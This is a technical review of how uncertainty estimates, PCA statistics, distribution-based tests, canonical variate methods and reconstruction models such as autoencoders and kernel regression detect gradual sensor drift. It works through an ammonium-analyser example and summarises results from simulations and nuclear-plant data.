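where ζ is the true input, εₓ is the input error and ε_y is the output noise. To make a prediction, the method draws many plausible values of ζ around the reading and runs each through the network. The resulting spread includes the uncertainty about the input. For a straight line, this adds b²σₓ² to the variance, where σₓ is the standard deviation of the input error.

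Martin and Elster tested the method on two synthetic functions. At the highest input noise, nominal 95% bands from ordinary dropout networks contained the true function 72% and 42% of the time. With errors-in-variables, the figures rose to 91% and 79%, but the predictions were no more accurate.

However, their input errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, whereas drift moves the mean. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) notes that existing networks that account for input uncertainty mostly assume normal noise. Martin and Elster also fix the ratio of input noise to output noise in advance, because the estimated input noise often shrank to zero when they let the model learn it.

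With only the instrument noise in the model, the ammonium estimate on day 30 is 22 ± 0.5 mg/L, and the true value is six standard deviations away. An engineer could add a drift term:

reading = true value + r·(days since calibration) + noise

Suppose the rate r is unknown, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 mg/L a day. After 30 days, the input uncertainty is √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04 mg/L, so the estimate becomes 22 ± 3.0 and the true value is just within one standard deviation. This works because the assumed standard deviation is realistic. If the engineer had assumed 0.01 mg/L a day, as for a regularly cleaned sensor, the uncertainty would be only ±0.6.

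The model therefore needs data on when the sensor was last accurate and how fast such sensors drift. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) uses past calibrations and Gaussian processes to predict how a sensor's calibration coefficients will change, and schedules the next calibration according to the uncertainty of that prediction. But this uncertainty grows with time whether or not the particular sensor has drifted, so staff can use it to decide when to recalibrate but not to detect a fault.

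A network may also fail to use information about input error. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, gave networks the standard deviation of each input as a second input. As this standard deviation rose, Monte Carlo dropout's confidence barely changed, while ensembles became clearly less confident. When the training data covered several noise levels, most of the methods learned to disregard the second input.

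Allowing for an error doesn't correct it either. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulated measurements that drifted while the physical system stayed the same. A robust controller stayed within its safety constraints but couldn't remove the bias, while a controller that adapted its model of the sensor restored tracking.

### Experiments with faulty inputs

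Studies of how sensor faults affect accuracy are easier to find than studies of how they affect uncertainty. Across nine datasets, *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) found widespread fragility in soft sensors, which are models that estimate one quantity from measurements of others. Windmann and colleagues inject faults, including drift, one at a time and measure the change in forecasting error.

The closest test that measures uncertainty is *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026), which trained five networks to correct the bias of a spacecraft gyroscope. The inputs were one-second windows of data from the gyroscope and two star trackers, which measure orientation without drifting. These came from 100 simulated runs of about 3.2 hours each. The researchers then added faults at three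 strengths, with a drift rate six times higher at the strongest than at the weakest.

Ensemble disagreement rose with each fault level and separated faulty from normal data much better than the networks' aleatoric estimates did. But every level combined drift with a bias step, correlated noise, vibration and frozen star-tracker readings, so the result doesn't show which fault caused the rise. The original data also contained a consistent gyroscope drift of about 30° per run, so the networks learned that drift as normal. The paper also states both that the faulty data were kept out of training and that the ensembles were retrained with them.

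Uncertainty may also rise too little to cover the model's errors. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) applied a temperature soft sensor to another unit of the same design. The predicted variance increased, but the 95% bands contained only 65% of the true values, down from 93.5% on the original unit. The paper attributes this to differences in the units' behaviour and in the sensitivity of their instruments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sensor error.

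*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores for corrupted observations and changed dynamics. The first, which the paper calls aleatoric, is the Mahalanobis distance of the observation from normal data. For the second, called epistemic, five networks predict how the observation will change in the next step. This score is the difference between their average prediction and the observed change, so it measures prediction error, not disagreement between the networks. The researchers trained the networks on noisy inputs paired with clean targets to make this score less sensitive to bad sensors.

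They tested the method on a simulated robot arm lifting a cube. A high observation score triggers a cleaner measurement, and a high dynamics score reduces the arm's actions by 30%. A comparison controller does both whenever either score is high. The table gives the share of time steps on which each score passed its threshold, and the share of 1,000 episodes that succeeded.

| | Sensor noise | Doubled cube mass | Both |
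| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation score high | 85.2% | 6.1% | 84.6% |
| Dynamics score high | 1.8% | 12.4% | 13.8% |
| Success, original policy | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Success, combined response | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Success, separate responses | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

The separate responses clearly helped, but the experiment provides little evidence about drift. Kumar and colleagues list calibration drift among the sensor problems they have in mind, but the only sensor fault they tested was zero-mean random noise, large enough to push most observations past the threshold. Their threshold allows about 5% false alarms. At that false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis distance of ammonium alone would flag only 9% of readings on day 30.

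The dynamics score would probably miss a slow drift too. It uses the change between consecutive readings, which removes all the accumulated error except what the last step added. The remedy also depends on the simulator, because it averages five new noisy measurements of the true state. On a real robot, averaging repeated readings from a biased sensor would leave the bias in place.

### When disagreement does rise

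Disagreement can rise when an error moves the input to a region with little training data. If the ammonium reading falls to 10 mg/L, three standard deviations below the mean, the variance in the linear model is ten times its minimum. Heavy noise can also raise disagreement. In *HypEMBER* (2026), an ensemble that estimates the value of a controller's actions disagreed more when the measurements were noisy.

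Disagreement can reveal a much smaller error when that error breaks a correlation between inputs. With several inputs, the variance in linear regression becomes (s²/n)(1 + D²), where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the model also uses the second signal, which has a correlation of 0.95 with ammonium, the average variance rises from 3s²/n to 6.7s²/n by day 30. Disagreement then catches 18% of drifted readings at 1% false alarms, the same share as the Mahalanobis distance does.

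An ensemble can detect drift only if its models respond differently when the drift breaks a relationship in the training data. Regularisation, which keeps a model's coefficients small, can suppress those differences. Mohammadi and colleagues add that an input with little influence during training may change greatly without raising the uncertainty. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues' networks made almost no use of the star trackers, even though these provided a drift-free reference.

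Hiding some sensors from each model can create useful differences between them. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) randomly masks different measurements for each member of a control ensemble, so a faulty sensor affects only some of them. The researchers tested a shifted reading, a failed sensor and gradually increasing noise. Ensembles whose members all received every measurement did not recover. For the ammonium analyser, masking would help only if the other inputs contained enough information to replace its reading.

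Even when uncertainty rises, software may respond by discarding a correct alarm. Mohammadi and colleagues discard a residual when its epistemic uncertainty is high, on the grounds that the model is outside its training range. In a test on a simulated pair of water tanks with sensor faults, leaks and blockages, false alarms fell from 9.1% to 2.2%, but missed detections rose from 23.0% to 43.8%. In about a fifth of the cases where a residual should have responded to a fault, it passed its alarm threshold, but the software discarded it because the uncertainty was high.

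## How large must a drift grow before PCA monitoring sees it?

PCA monitoring computes two statistics, SPE and T², from the same measurements, and they need very different amounts of drift to raise an alarm. In the ammonium example, SPE flags half of the readings once the error reaches about 4 mg/L, on day 41, while T² doesn't flag half until the error reaches about 25 mg/L, on day 254.

### From measurements to T² and SPE

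Engineers fit the PCA model to data from normal operation. They first standardise each measurement by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a flow and a temperature count equally. They then compute the covariance matrix of the standardised data and its eigenvectors p₁, p₂ and so on, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the data along pᵢ. The model keeps the l directions with the largest variances.

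The modeller chooses how many directions to keep. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022), Cartocci, Costante and colleagues modelled 18 sensors on a light aircraft and kept 14 directions, the fewest that accounted for at least 98% of the variance.

For each new standardised measurement x, the software computes a score tᵢ = pᵢᵀx along each kept direction, and then the two statistics:

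T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₗ²/λₗ

SPE = ‖x − (t₁p₁ + … + tₗpₗ)‖²

T² is large when the plant is far from its average state relative to its normal variation in each kept direction. SPE is large when the measurements break the relationships that held in the training data. Each statistic has its own alarm limit.

### How big a fault has to be

Dunia and Qin (1998), in *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, describe a fault by its direction and give conditions under which PCA can detect it. Let f be the size of the fault and ξ its direction, a vector of length 1. If only one sensor is faulty, ξ has a 1 in that sensor's place and zeros elsewhere. The measurement is then

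x = x* + f·ξ

where x* is what healthy sensors would have reported. Only the part of ξ that lies outside the kept directions affects SPE. Call this part ξ̃ and its length ‖ξ̃‖.

If the SPE limit is δ², the normal residual is no longer than δ on 99% of samples. At worst it points exactly against the fault and cancels a length δ of it. What remains still exceeds the limit if

|f| > 2δ/‖ξ̃‖

PCA monitoring is certain to detect a drift above this size as long as the healthy part of the measurement stays within its own limit. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults Based on Moving Average* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) points out that normally distributed data allow no stronger guarantee, because the healthy part can always take a value extreme enough to hide a fault.

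SPE can flag half of the samples at a smaller fault size, because the normal residual is as likely to add to the error as to offset it. If the model discards only one direction, this happens at |f| = δ/‖ξ̃‖, which is half the size needed to guarantee detection. If the model discards several directions, noise in the others also raises SPE, so a slightly smaller fault is enough.

The same argument works for T², except that T² divides the fault's component in each kept direction by the standard deviation of the normal data in that direction.

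### The ammonium analyser and its second signal

Let z₁ be the standardised ammonium reading and z₂ the standardised second signal. Their correlation is 0.95, so the PCA directions are (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.95, and (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 0.05. Keeping only the first direction accounts for 97.5% of the variance. The two statistics become

T² = (z₁ + z₂)²/3.9

SPE = (z₁ − z₂)²/2

T² therefore monitors the sum of the signals and SPE monitors their difference. The 99% limits are 6.63 for T² and 0.33 for SPE.

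A drift in the analyser changes the sum and the difference by the same amount. But in normal operation the sum has a standard deviation of 1.97 and the difference 0.32, so the drift is over six times larger in the difference when measured in standard deviations.

| | SPE | T² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings flagged at 3 mg/L (day 30) | 25% | 1.4% |
| Error at which it flags half | 4.1 mg/L (day 41) | 25.4 mg/L (day 254) |
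| Error at which detection is certain | 8.1 mg/L (day 82) | 50.9 mg/L (day 509) |

T² performs so badly because PCA keeps the directions in which the plant varies most, and T² divides by that variation. An analyser with an error of 25.4 mg/L would read below zero on an average day, so a simple check for impossible values would find the fault long before T² did.

These percentages are for a single day's reading. A plant that checks SPE every day has about an even chance of at least one alarm by day 20. But a healthy analyser also has an 18% chance of a false alarm within 20 days, so a single alarm doesn't show whether the analyser is drifting.

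SPE also does slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance of the pair, which flags half of the readings on day 45. Nearly all the evidence of the drift (97.5% of the squared distance) is in the direction that PCA discards, so including the direction it keeps mostly adds noise. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), a paper on heating and ventilation systems, also notes that engineers usually detect faults with SPE.

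That paper uses a combined index, which divides each statistic by its limit and adds the results. For the ammonium pair, this index is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 6.63, so it also takes until day 45. A plant can instead monitor T² and SPE separately with 99.5% limits, which keeps the total false alarm rate at about 1%. SPE then flags half of the readings on day 44. Either way, covering faults that SPE can't detect delays detection of the drift by only a few days.

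### Drifts within the kept directions

SPE can't detect a fault that lies entirely in the kept directions, however large it grows, because ξ̃ is zero. The ammonium pair has such a fault if both instruments drift down by the same number of standard deviations. T² then flags half of the readings only once the ammonium error reaches 12.7 mg/L, on day 127.

A sensor whose readings are unrelated to all the others has the same problem. PCA gives it a direction of its own, and a model that keeps that direction reproduces the sensor's error perfectly. Suppose the ammonium analyser had no related signal and the model kept the analyser's direction and one other. T² would then flag half of the readings once the error reached about 14 mg/L, on day 144.

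Dunia and Qin describe the discarded directions as a subspace that faults "may occupy" in *Joint diagnosis of process and sensor faults using principal component analysis*. The more directions the model discards, the more of a sensor fault ends up there on average, because the values of ‖ξ̃‖² for all the sensors add up to the number of discarded directions. Cartocci and colleagues' model discards 4 of 18, so on average only 22% of the squared size of a fault in one sensor reaches SPE, and the model reproduces the rest. A rule that keeps 98% of the variance can therefore make the model more accurate while leaving less of a fault for SPE to measure.

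### Averaging over time

Both statistics score one sample at a time, but a drift persists while noise changes sign. *Novel multivariate q-sigma rule focusing on process variation for incipient fault detection* (Chen and Luo, 2020) explains that squared distances discard this information. Several residuals in a row on the same side of zero suggest a fault, even if none of them passes the limit. Conversely, two successive alarms may come from noise in two different variables, and a distance can't distinguish this from a persistent fault in one variable.

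Their remedy is to raise an alarm when several successive residuals of the same variable pass a lowered limit on the same side. In their simulations, this detected incipient faults earlier than the other methods they tried, with the fewest false alarms. For the ammonium pair, one such rule raises an alarm when five successive differences are all at least half a standard deviation from the mean on the same side. It has a false alarm rate of 0.6% and a 50% chance of flagging the drift on day 28.

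A plain average of the same five differences does better, reaching the halfway point on day 22 at the same false alarm rate. It does so because it uses the size of each difference as well as its sign.

The formula for the average is simple. Zhao and colleagues show that with N training samples and a window of W samples, the limit on the T² of the average is the single-sample limit multiplied by

(N + W)/(W(N + 1))

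When N is large, this is about 1/W, so the smallest detectable constant error shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. It can't shrink to zero, because the training mean is an estimate. If the ammonium model had a year of daily training data, monitoring would miss a constant error of less than about 0.2 mg/L more than half the time, however long the window.

A ramp adds a delay because the average includes older, smaller errors. The table shows when the averaged difference between the two signals passes its 99% limit half the time.

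| Window | Day of half detection | Error that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 41 | 4.1 mg/L |
| 7 days | 18 | 1.8 mg/L |
| 12 days | 17 | 1.7 mg/L |
| 30 days | 21 | 2.1 mg/L |
| 90 days | 27 | 2.7 mg/L |

The best averaging window depends on the drift rate. At 0.01 mg/L a day, the rate for a regularly cleaned sensor, it is about 55 days. With that window, the detection rate reaches 50% on day 82, when the error is 0.8 mg/L. Without averaging, it would take 407 days to reach 50%.

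Averaging 12 SPE values instead of 12 signed differences moves the halfway point from day 17 to about day 23, because squaring removes the sign before the noise can cancel. In *Incipient fault detection with smoothing techniques in statistical process monitoring*, Ji, He and colleagues (2017) combine ordinary and exponentially weighted averages with the usual statistics. Pilario and Cao (2018), in *Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Process Incipient Fault Detection*, say that this approach made detection more sensitive only for certain smoothing settings.

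These gains assume independent samples. Suppose each day's difference had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, fading geometrically over longer gaps. Averaging 12 days would then reduce the standard deviation by only 17%, instead of the 71% expected for independent samples. Zhao, He and colleagues (2020) warn in *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average* that the theory behind equal and exponential weights holds only for independent samples. They derive better weights from the correlations between samples and prove that equal weights are best when the samples are independent.

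### Comparing whole distributions

Another family of methods compares the distribution of recent data with the distribution in training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

where p is the recent distribution and q the reference. It is zero only when the two are the same. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are d standard deviations apart, it is d²/2.

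*Incipient Fault Detection and Diagnosis Based on Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Harmouche, Delpha and Diallo, 2014) applies this measure to PCA scores. In the paper's simulations, it detected incipient faults that the distance statistics missed, partly because it uses many samples at once. This also delays detection until those samples have been collected.

In the ammonium example, the drift has shifted the data by day 30 by 0.30 standard deviations in the kept direction and 1.90 in the discarded one, which gives divergences of 0.046 and 1.8. A divergence estimated from a finite sample is rarely zero, even when nothing is wrong. With n healthy samples and a known variance, it exceeds 3.3/n in 1% of windows. If that value were the alarm threshold and the error stayed at 3 mg/L, detecting the drift half the time would take about 72 daily samples in the kept direction but only 2 in the discarded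 one.

An average would need the same numbers, because the divergence between two bell curves with equal variance depends only on the difference between their means. The divergence therefore adds no evidence about a steady offset. It is more useful for faults that also change the spread or shape of the data.

Dropping directions can also remove the evidence here. *Enhancement of Incipient Fault Detection and Estimation using the Multivariate Kullback-Leibler Divergence* addresses this loss by computing the divergence jointly for several variables, and reports better results than the PCA version. Youssef, Delpha and Diallo (2016), in *An Optimal Fault Detection Threshold For Early Detection Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, improve detection by setting the threshold according to the noise level and the fault's severity. An engineer using their method must decide in advance how small a fault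 is worth detecting.

### Predicting the present from the recent past

Canonical variate analysis (CVA) accounts for how a process changes over time by finding the combinations of past measurements that correlate most strongly with combinations of later ones. Ordinary CVA monitoring then computes T² and the residual statistic Q from the past combinations alone.

Pilario and Cao's extension, canonical variate dissimilarity analysis (CVDA), also uses the later measurements. It predicts each combination of later measurements from the paired combination of past ones, and its index is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the prediction errors. A new sample enters the five-sample "future" window first, so it can raise an alarm sooner than if the index used only past measurements.

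The test of CVDA used a simulated reactor with a cooling jacket and automatic temperature control. The simulation produced one sample a minute and changed the feed and coolant conditions at random every hour. Each fault began after 200 minutes, and detection required five alarms in a row. Seven of the ten faults were sensor drifts, and the results for each are averages over 250 runs. The table gives the detection delays for five of the drifts, along with the sensor error at the CVDA alarm (the drift rate multiplied by the delay).

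| Drifting sensor | Drift per minute | CVA T² | CVA Q | CVDA | Error at CVDA alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor temperature | 0.05 K | 0.87 h | 0.53 h | 0.37 h | 1.1 K |
| Jacket temperature | 0.05 K | 1.48 h | 0.80 h | 0.53 h | 1.6 K |
| Coolant inlet temperature | 0.05 K | 3.90 h | 2.90 h | 2.19 h | 6.6 K |
| Feed temperature | 0.05 K | 2.82 h | 4.41 h | 2.50 h | 7.5 K |
| Coolant flow | −0.1 L/min | 5.22 h | 3.38 h | 2.37 h | 14.2 L/min |

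CVDA detected every drift sooner than both CVA statistics, including drifts in the two concentration sensors missing from the table (0.15 and 1.44 hours). All four temperature sensors drifted at the same rate, but the feed temperature error had to grow almost seven times as large as the reactor temperature error before it was detected. This is likely because the simulation varied the feed temperature at random, while the controller held the reactor temperature steady.

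Two methods that compare the statistics of 120-minute windows did much worse. One, DISSIM, detected none of the seven sensor drifts, and the other missed three. Pilario and Cao attribute this to the fact that the methods do not account for process dynamics. A long window alone therefore does not guarantee that a method will detect a small drift.

CVDA raised somewhat more false alarms than ordinary CVA. All limits were set at the 99.9% level, which should give 0.1% false alarms, but CVDA's rate in the sensor-drift tests was between 0.57% and 1.12%. Most false alarms came when operating conditions changed abruptly. At one sample a minute, a rate of 0.8% means about 12 false alarms a day, although the requirement for five in a row would remove many.

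The drifts in this test were also very fast. At 0.05 K a minute, a temperature sensor would be wrong by 72 K after a day. CVDA may do less well on a drift that takes weeks, because the past and future windows then contain almost the same error. Suppose a combination of past measurements has a correlation of 0.95 with its future counterpart, and the same constant offset of one standard deviation affects both. The prediction removes 95% of the offset, and the remaining 0.05 standard deviations is only 0.16 of the prediction error's normal standard deviation. CVDA could still detect such a drift through changes in the relationships between sensors, but the delays in the table don't show how well.

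*Data-Driven Incipient Fault Detection via Canonical Variate Dissimilarity* (Wu, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) added kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, to the same approach. In one example run of the reactor simulation, a sensor drift began at 200 minutes. The new method detected it 4 hours later, at 440 minutes, which was 5 minutes sooner than the fastest of three other kernel methods (445, 480 and 580 minutes).

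### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Researchers have tested many of these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant that the Eastman Chemical Company introduced as a control problem in 1993. It has 52 measured and manipulated variables and about 20 standard faults. Faults 3, 9 and 15 are notoriously hard to detect.

None of these three faults is a drift, although *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection* (2021) calls them "incipient faults". *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) lists fault 3 as a step in the temperature of a feed stream, fault 9 as random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 as a sticking cooling-water valve. The standard set does include a slow drift, fault 13, but *SensorSCAN* (2022) describes it as a drift in reaction kinetics. That is a real change in the process, and the sensors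 measure it correctly.

*Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) compares PCA, kernel PCA, an autoencoder and its own new method on fault 15. Each method was trained on 500 normal samples and tested on 160 normal samples followed by 800 faulty ones.

| Method | Faulty samples detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 5.75% | 1.88% |
| Kernel PCA | 5.12% | 0.63% |
| Autoencoder | 3.62% | 0.63% |
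| Second-order component analysis | 5.62% | 0.00% |

Every method missed at least 94% of the faulty samples, so a nonlinear model made little difference here.

*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the simulator together and put each fault into only one of them. PCA failed to detect faults 3, 4 and 9, while three methods that allow for curved relationships had some success. The paper attributes the difference to the nonlinear structure of the data. It also notes that putting the fault in a single copy made detection harder, so the result isn't directly comparable with tests on one plant.

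*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that dynamic PCA, which adds past measurements to PCA, doesn't help much with the three hard faults either. It also reports that combining PCA with a CUSUM does detect them, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* cites earlier work that found no observable change in the mean, variance or higher-order variation of the data under these faults. Many studies therefore leave them out, which raises the average detection rates they report. *Explainability* (2021) excludes all three, the cases most like a small, hidden fault, and gives average rates of 61.77% for T² and 74.72% for SPE, using PCA with 15 directions.

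Feedback control can hide a fault. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "controllable" faults in the benchmark, for which the control system compensates so well that the process state barely changes. Missing such a fault may do little harm. But when the sensor inside the control loop drifts, the controller keeps the false reading at the setpoint by moving the real quantity away from it. Any sign of the fault then has to come from other measurements or from the controller's output. PCA's poor results on the benchmark's faults 3, 9 and 15 confirm that it can miss small disturbances, but they don't measure how it handles a drifting sensor.

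### PCA alarms that start an AI agent

PCA monitoring now also triggers some AI systems to act. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated acetone plant supervised by agents based on large language models. When PCA confirms a fault, the system diagnoses the cause and an agent proposes actions, such as starting a spare pump or changing a setpoint. Ordinary controllers and safety interlocks keep running beneath the agents.

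The PCA model uses 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight controllers, so it can detect unusually high controller effort even when the variable being controlled looks normal. It keeps 23 of the 42 directions, which account for 95.6% of the variance. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted it to 3,040 samples that included routine disturbances and reduced production, and they raised the T² limit from a theoretical 42.1 to 67.9 to allow for these conditions. A fault in the kept directions therefore has to be roughly 27% larger to reach the raised limit.

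A fault counts as confirmed when either statistic exceeds its limit for three samples in a row. This rule reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small faults. In the ammonium example, applying it to SPE would move the halfway point from day 41 to about day 55.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 test scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the proposed actions, agents using three of the four language models reduced this to between 5 and 8. Most faults were sudden, such as pump failures, and the slowest developed over minutes. The only sensor fault was an immediate bias of −1.2 bar in the measurement of a 3.0 bar reactor pressure. In the initial decision protocol, neither a process alarm nor a saturated controller could trigger the agent on its own, so a drift that stayed below both PCA limits would never have triggered it.

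## Why do autoencoders and other reconstruction models follow a drifting sensor?

A reconstruction model estimates each sensor's value from all the sensors, including that sensor itself. When a sensor drifts, its estimate moves in the same direction, so the residual shows only part of the error. In the ammonium example, the one-component PCA model's estimate moves by half of the drift. On day 30 the analyser reads 3 mg/L too low, but the drift has changed its residual by only 1.5 mg/L.

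Nuclear plants have a practical reason to measure this effect, because their staff traditionally recalibrate every safety sensor at each refuelling outage, although fewer than 5% need any correction. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (three volumes, 2006–2008), which University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examines whether software could find the few that do. It concentrates on autoencoders, kernel regression and the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET). *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) explains that the power industry's research institute had considered or applied these methods, or that vendors already sold them.

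### How the models estimate a reading

An autoencoder rebuilds all the readings from a compressed version, which in one of the study's tests was three numbers for 13 plant sensors.

Kernel regression instead stores samples from healthy operation. For each new set of readings x, it measures the distance dᵢ to every stored sample Xᵢ, turns the distances into weights and averages the samples:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2h²)

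x̂ = (w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the ammonium analyser reads 22 mg/L when the water contains 25, the model uses the drifted reading to calculate the distances. Stored days with less ammonium then get more weight, and the estimate falls.

MSET, which Argonne National Laboratory developed for nuclear plants, uses the same kind of weights, but multiplies them by the inverse of a matrix of similarities among the stored samples instead of dividing them by their sum. NRC's second volume shows that this amounts to kernel regression with a more complicated kernel. MSET is designed so that its estimate equals the input when the input matches a stored sample. If a set of readings that includes a drifted one happens to match a stored healthy sample, the residual is therefore zero.

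### Auto-sensitivity and cross-sensitivity

Auto-sensitivity, S, is the fraction of a sensor's error that its own estimate follows. Suppose the healthy reading is x and its estimate is x̂. If the sensor drifts by d, the reading becomes x + d and the estimate becomes x̂ + Sd, so

residual = (x + d) − (x̂ + Sd) = (x − x̂) + (1 − S)d

Let U be the model's uncertainty, here the half-width of a band that contains 95% of healthy residuals. The drift's contribution reaches the edge of this band when

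d = U/(1 − S)

If a model's estimate follows a fraction S of a sensor's drift, the residual changes by only 1 − S times the drift. With an uncertainty of 1% and S = 0.2, the sensor has to drift by 1.25% before the change in the residual equals the uncertainty. If S = 1, the estimate follows the whole drift and the residual never changes.

In a nonlinear model, S can differ between operating conditions. The NRC calculates S by adding an artificial error to one input at a time and averaging the response over many samples. If the responses vary widely, the NRC advises averaging only the worst 5% or 10%, because an overall average could hide conditions where the model follows nearly all of the drift.

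Cross-sensitivity measures how far one sensor's estimate moves when a different sensor drifts. The ammonium PCA model estimates each signal as the average of the two, in standard deviations, so its auto-sensitivity and cross-sensitivity are both 0.5. By day 30, the drift has changed the analyser's residual by −0.3 standard deviations and the healthy signal's by +0.3, so the residuals show that the two instruments disagree but not which one is wrong.

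### When a high auto-sensitivity delays detection

A model that follows its inputs closely also has smaller residuals when the sensors are healthy. This can offset the loss of signal completely. The table compares several models of the ammonium pair, with U calculated from each model's healthy residuals. The kernel regression figures assume plenty of stored samples, in which case

S = ½ × [1.95/(1.95 + h²) + 0.05/(0.05 + h²)]

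where 1.95 and 0.05 are the variances in the two PCA directions.

| Model | S | Residual from a 3 mg/L drift | U | U/(1 − S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel regression, h = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.26 mg/L | 0.26 mg/L | 3.1 mg/L |
| Kernel regression, h = 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 mg/L | 0.72 mg/L | 3.1 mg/L |
| Kernel regression, h = 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.42 mg/L | 1.70 mg/L | 3.6 mg/L |
| Kernel regression, h = 1 | 0.35 | 1.94 mg/L | 3.60 mg/L | 5.6 mg/L |
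| One-component PCA | 0.50 | 1.50 mg/L | 1.55 mg/L | 3.1 mg/L |
| Prediction from the second signal only | 0 | 3.00 mg/L | 3.06 mg/L | 3.1 mg/L |

The narrowest kernel follows 91% of the drift but detects it as early as a model that ignores the analyser's reading. The widest kernel has a much lower S but does worst, because it averages over so many days that its estimates move towards the training mean. These limits are for a 5% false alarm rate. At 1%, the PCA model's limit is the 4.1 mg/L at which SPE flags half of the readings.

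A high auto-sensitivity delays detection when U stays the same, as it does when engineers set a fixed alarm limit such as a calibration tolerance. For example, with a limit of 1.5 mg/L, a model with S = 0.5 detects the drift at 3 mg/L, on day 30. With S = 0.9, the error has to reach 15 mg/L, which takes 150 days. Uncertainty that doesn't shrink as the model copies more, such as rounding in the data, has the same effect.

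This tendency to follow the drift also matters if the software passes the model's estimate to the controller as a corrected measurement. When the water contains 25 mg/L and the analyser reads 22, a model with S = 0.9 estimates about 22.3, which corrects only about 0.3 mg/L of the 3 mg/L error.

### Why training encourages copying

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input readings, so a network that copied every input exactly would have no training error and an auto-sensitivity of 1. Compression is meant to prevent this copying, but it only partly succeeds. For example, Cartocci and colleagues' PCA model of aircraft sensors has an average auto-sensitivity of 0.78.

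A deep autoencoder can also learn to copy its input if its compressed layer is wide enough. Copying is a simple rule that works on faulty readings as well as healthy ones, so the network may reproduce a drift it has never encountered. Adding an error to one input and measuring how far the corresponding output moves is a better test than reconstruction error on healthy data.

NRC's second volume reports this for all three methods on four simulated signals, with a drift of two standard deviations added to each signal in turn. The table shows the averages over the four signals.

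| Method | Mean squared error | Auto-sensitivity | Cross-sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel regression | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| MSET | 0.082 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.077 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Kernel regression had by far the lowest error and the highest auto-sensitivity. The researchers measured error against the sensors' own readings, so a model could improve its score by copying the noise in those readings. The ranking may not hold on other data. Only two of the four signals were closely correlated, and the researchers caution against choosing a method based on one dataset.

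### Measurements on a nuclear plant

The NRC's third volume applied kernel regression to readings that a plant recorded at high power in 2001. One model covered three sensors that measure the same water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the reactor's coolant pressure. Another covered nine flow and pressure sensors. Each model stored 500 samples chosen from 30,000. Uncertainty and detectable drift are percentages of the sensor's span, the range it can measure.

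| Sensors | Auto-sensitivity | Uncertainty U | Smallest detectable drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressuriser level (3) | 0.43–0.71 | 0.07–0.20% | 0.20–0.36% |
| Feedwater flow (2) | 0.42–0.45 | 0.82–0.84% | 1.44–1.48% |
| Steam flow (2) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.90% | 2.34–3.13% |
| Turbine pressure (2) | 0.08–0.16 | 0.24–1.84% | 0.26–2.21% |
| Steam pressure (3) | 0.37–0.43 | 0.04–0.08% | 0.07–0.15% |

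The detectable drifts come from the volume's appendix and match U/(1 − S). The volume's main text gives values roughly 10% to 70% higher for the same models, without explanation.

For five of the twelve sensors, the model missed the study's general goal of detecting a drift of about 1%. For one steam flow sensor, an auto-sensitivity of 0.71 raised the smallest detectable drift from 0.90% to 3.13%. For one turbine pressure sensor, the smallest detectable drift was 2.21%, mostly because the model's uncertainty was large. That sensor's auto-sensitivity was only 0.16, so reducing it would have helped very little.

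NRC's second volume tested a rule on a feedwater flow sensor that raised an alarm as soon as the uncertainty band around the filtered residual crossed a 1% tolerance. The researchers added a drift that grew steadily to −1% over 200 samples, and kernel regression detected it consistently from about the 105th sample, when the error was roughly 0.5%. A wider band triggers alarms earlier but leaves less room for healthy variation. The band for one steam flow sensor was already ±0.93%, so even a slight drift would have required recalibration.

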